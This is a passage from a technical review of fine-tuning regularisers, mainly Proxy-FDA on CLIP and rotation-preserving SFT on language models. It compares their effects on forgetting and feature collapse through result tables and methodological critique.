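In *Proxy-FDA*, Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025) come much closer to testing transfer. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on each of ten datasets in turn. After each run, they trained linear probes on the other datasets and compared the probes' accuracy with that of probes trained on the original encoder. This measures functional collapse against a pretrained baseline, which the text studies of R3F and REPINA lack.

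Their method preserves which images are neighbours. In each batch, feature distribution alignment (FDA) finds the images whose pretrained features are most similar to those of image i. It then adds a penalty for every pair i and j:

log(1 + exp(w_ij (b − cos(x_i, x_j)/τ))).

Here x_i and x_j are the current features, and τ and b are learned numbers. If i and j were neighbours before fine-tuning, w_ij is their original cosine similarity, and the penalty falls as they move closer together. If they were not neighbours, w_ij is minus that similarity, and the penalty normally falls as they move apart. The penalty doesn't use labels, so two white dogs of different breeds can remain neighbours, which helps preserve information about colour that a breed classifier might discard. The full method, Proxy-FDA, also generates artificial feature vectors to compensate for small datasets.

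Two baselines restrict individual values instead. L2SP penalises how far each weight moves, and LDIFS penalises how far each image's features move. All the methods in the table except ordinary fine-tuning start from a head trained by linear probing. The last column shows the change in probe accuracy on the other datasets, averaged over the ten fine-tuning runs.

| Method | What it restricts | Accuracy on fine-tuning dataset | Change on other datasets |
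|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 91.90% | −4.37 points |
| LP-FT | Only the starting head | 91.55% | −2.59 points |
| L2SP | Movement of weights | 90.69% | +0.29 points |
| LDIFS | Movement of features | 91.66% | +0.86 points |
| FDA | Neighbours | 91.86% | +1.39 points |
| Proxy-FDA | Neighbours, with artificial features | 91.82% | +1.54 points |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the features less useful for other datasets in all ten runs. The average drop ranged from about 1 point after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 to 11 points after fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers. Proxy-FDA turned these drops into small gains in every run and barely reduced accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset. It increased training time by 17%.

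These results show that functional collapse occurs in CLIP and that developers can prevent it. They provide less evidence about geometric collapse, because the main comparison does not include effective rank or neural collapse. Huang and colleagues did track two distances between the original and fine-tuned features while fine-tuning on satellite images. FDA and Proxy-FDA moved the features further from their original positions than LDIFS did, yet caused less forgetting. The other distance, which compares the overall arrangement of the two sets of features, ranked the methods in line with how much they forgot. This supports the idea that relations between inputs matter more than absolute positions, but the detailed comparison covers only one fine-tuning dataset.

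### Preserving the strongest directions of the weights

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, but restricts their weights. For each selected weight matrix W, it computes the k output directions and k input directions with the largest singular values before fine-tuning. With these as the columns of U and V, it adds the penalty

λ ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²,

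where W₀ is the pretrained matrix. The penalty covers only the part of the change that connects the strongest input directions to the strongest output directions. If k is 0, the method is ordinary SFT. If k is as large as possible, the penalty covers every change to the matrix and becomes a plain weight anchor, like L2SP. The default is k = 768, and it increases computing time by 6%.

Despite its name, the method barely penalises some rotations. Suppose it protects a single direction with a singular value of 3, and training turns the output by 10 degrees towards an unprotected direction. The squared change in the weights is about 0.27, but the penalty before multiplying by λ is only 0.002. The method penalises rotations among the protected directions much more heavily. In practice, it still reduced the overall rotation of the dominant directions.

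The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 instruction models on mathematics, then tested each model on six mathematics benchmarks and six others covering science, general knowledge, instruction-following, safety and truthfulness. The table shows average scores, with four sampled answers per question on the non-mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Method | Mathematics | Other benchmarks |
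|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | Base | 17.64 | 41.57 |
| | SFT | 25.70 | 43.31 |
| | Rotation-preserving SFT | 26.01 | 43.40 |
| Qwen, 7B | Base | 36.53 | 54.08 |
| | SFT | 37.81 | 52.66 |
| | Rotation-preserving SFT | 39.20 | 53.41 |
| Qwen, 3B | Base | 26.65 | 47.32 |
| | SFT | 25.65 | 41.12 |
| | Rotation-preserving SFT | 26.86 | 42.76 |

The penalty did not reduce mathematics scores, but it improved scores on other tasks by only 0.09, 0.75 and 1.64 points over SFT. The smaller Qwen model still lost most of the points that it lost under ordinary SFT. The study also tested two methods that reweight the training examples or tokens. One of them, dynamic fine-tuning, preserved slightly more of both Qwen models' performance on other tasks than the penalty did, but left them worse at mathematics than the base models.

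The researchers also report that the average hidden states stayed closer to those of the base model. This isn't evidence that the method prevented collapse, because a new head can compensate for a shift in the average.

### Collapse or change in general?

All these penalties also limit the change in weights and outputs, which may reduce overfitting. The most useful comparison is with L2SP, a plain weight penalty that isn't designed to preserve any particular geometry. In the CLIP experiments, L2SP achieved about 70% of Proxy-FDA's improvement over LP-FT on other datasets. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on house numbers, cars and satellite images in turn, L2SP achieved half. It also reduced accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset more than the feature-based methods did, so preserving neighbours does seem to help beyond limiting the change in weights.

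The language-model study varied the number of protected directions. This comparison uses only one sampled answer per question on the other benchmarks.

| Method | Llama: mathematics | Llama: other | Qwen 7B: mathematics | Qwen 7B: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 17.64 | 40.58 | 36.53 | 55.26 |
| SFT | 25.69 | 41.55 | 37.81 | 51.11 |
| LoRA | 18.90 | 41.11 | 35.20 | 48.64 |
| 768 directions protected | 26.01 | 45.19 | 39.20 | 53.15 |
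| 2,048 directions protected | 23.97 | 42.99 | 38.39 | 54.57 |
| Plain weight anchor | 18.24 | 41.10 | 37.13 | 55.21 |

On Qwen, the plain anchor recovered almost all of the performance lost on other benchmarks and scored less than a point below SFT on mathematics. Protecting the strongest directions was therefore not necessary to prevent forgetting. On Llama, the anchor prevented nearly all learning, while protecting 768 directions seemed to improve scores on both mathematics and the other benchmarks.

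There are several reasons to be cautious about the Llama result. The gain over SFT on other benchmarks is 3.64 points with one answer per question, but only 0.09 with four. Protecting more directions at the same λ also strengthens the total penalty, so a weaker anchor might have worked on Llama. The comparison lacks a control that protects 768 random directions, which would show whether choosing the strongest ones matters. The researchers also recommend choosing k with gradients computed on out-of-domain data, so the method may use some information about the kind of data it is tested on.

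Weight penalties may also prevent collapse, because a network whose weights barely move cannot change its features much. Their success therefore doesn't rule out collapse as the cause of forgetting. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare models with equal weight and output changes but different degrees of collapse. KL divergence would be a natural measure of output change, since limiting it can also preserve performance on other tasks.

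Two results show benefits or losses that probably do not depend on collapsed features:

- Huang and colleagues added Proxy-FDA to CoOp, which keeps CLIP's weights fixed and learns part of the text prompts that describe the classes. Accuracy on new classes rose from 63.22% to 73.67%, although the image features could not have collapsed. The penalty must have improved the text side of the classifier, which acts as the head.
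- After ordinary SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 52.66 on the other benchmarks, below its base score of 54.08. Reinforcement learning on more mathematics problems then raised the score to 55.15. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have retaught the missing science and general knowledge, so much of it was probably still in the model.

Freezing the component that changes most can also fail to preserve robustness. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) used CKA to compare vision transformers before and after fine-tuning, and found that the output of one component in the sixth block changed most. In a model pretrained on two billion captioned images, freezing that component lowered the robustness score from −38.1 to −50.1, where lower is worse. The component's output could still change because its input came from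 earlier layers that continued to train. But the result shows that the harm does not necessarily begin where features change most.

### Raising diversity directly

The clearest test would use a penalty that acts only on diversity, but its effect would depend on which directions it preserved. In the toy encoder, a penalty that kept only the directions unrelated to sentiment and topic would raise the effective rank without helping either head.

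In their isotropy experiments, neither Ding and colleagues nor Rudman and Eickhoff found a reliable benefit from spreading features more evenly, but neither study measured transfer to other tasks. Razdaibiedina and colleagues did, and found that their method, REPINA, improved both transfer and feature diversity. But REPINA also prevented failed training runs, so its benefit may not come from diversity.

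The best evidence for preventing collapse comes from Harun and colleagues' experiments on image networks. Adding a penalty that pushes feature vectors apart reduced the average error on other datasets by 2.7 percentage points, though a stronger penalty reduced it slightly less. They trained these networks from scratch, so the comparison suggests that some protection against collapse can help during pretraining. They did not test whether the same penalty would preserve a pretrained model's useful features during fine-tuning.
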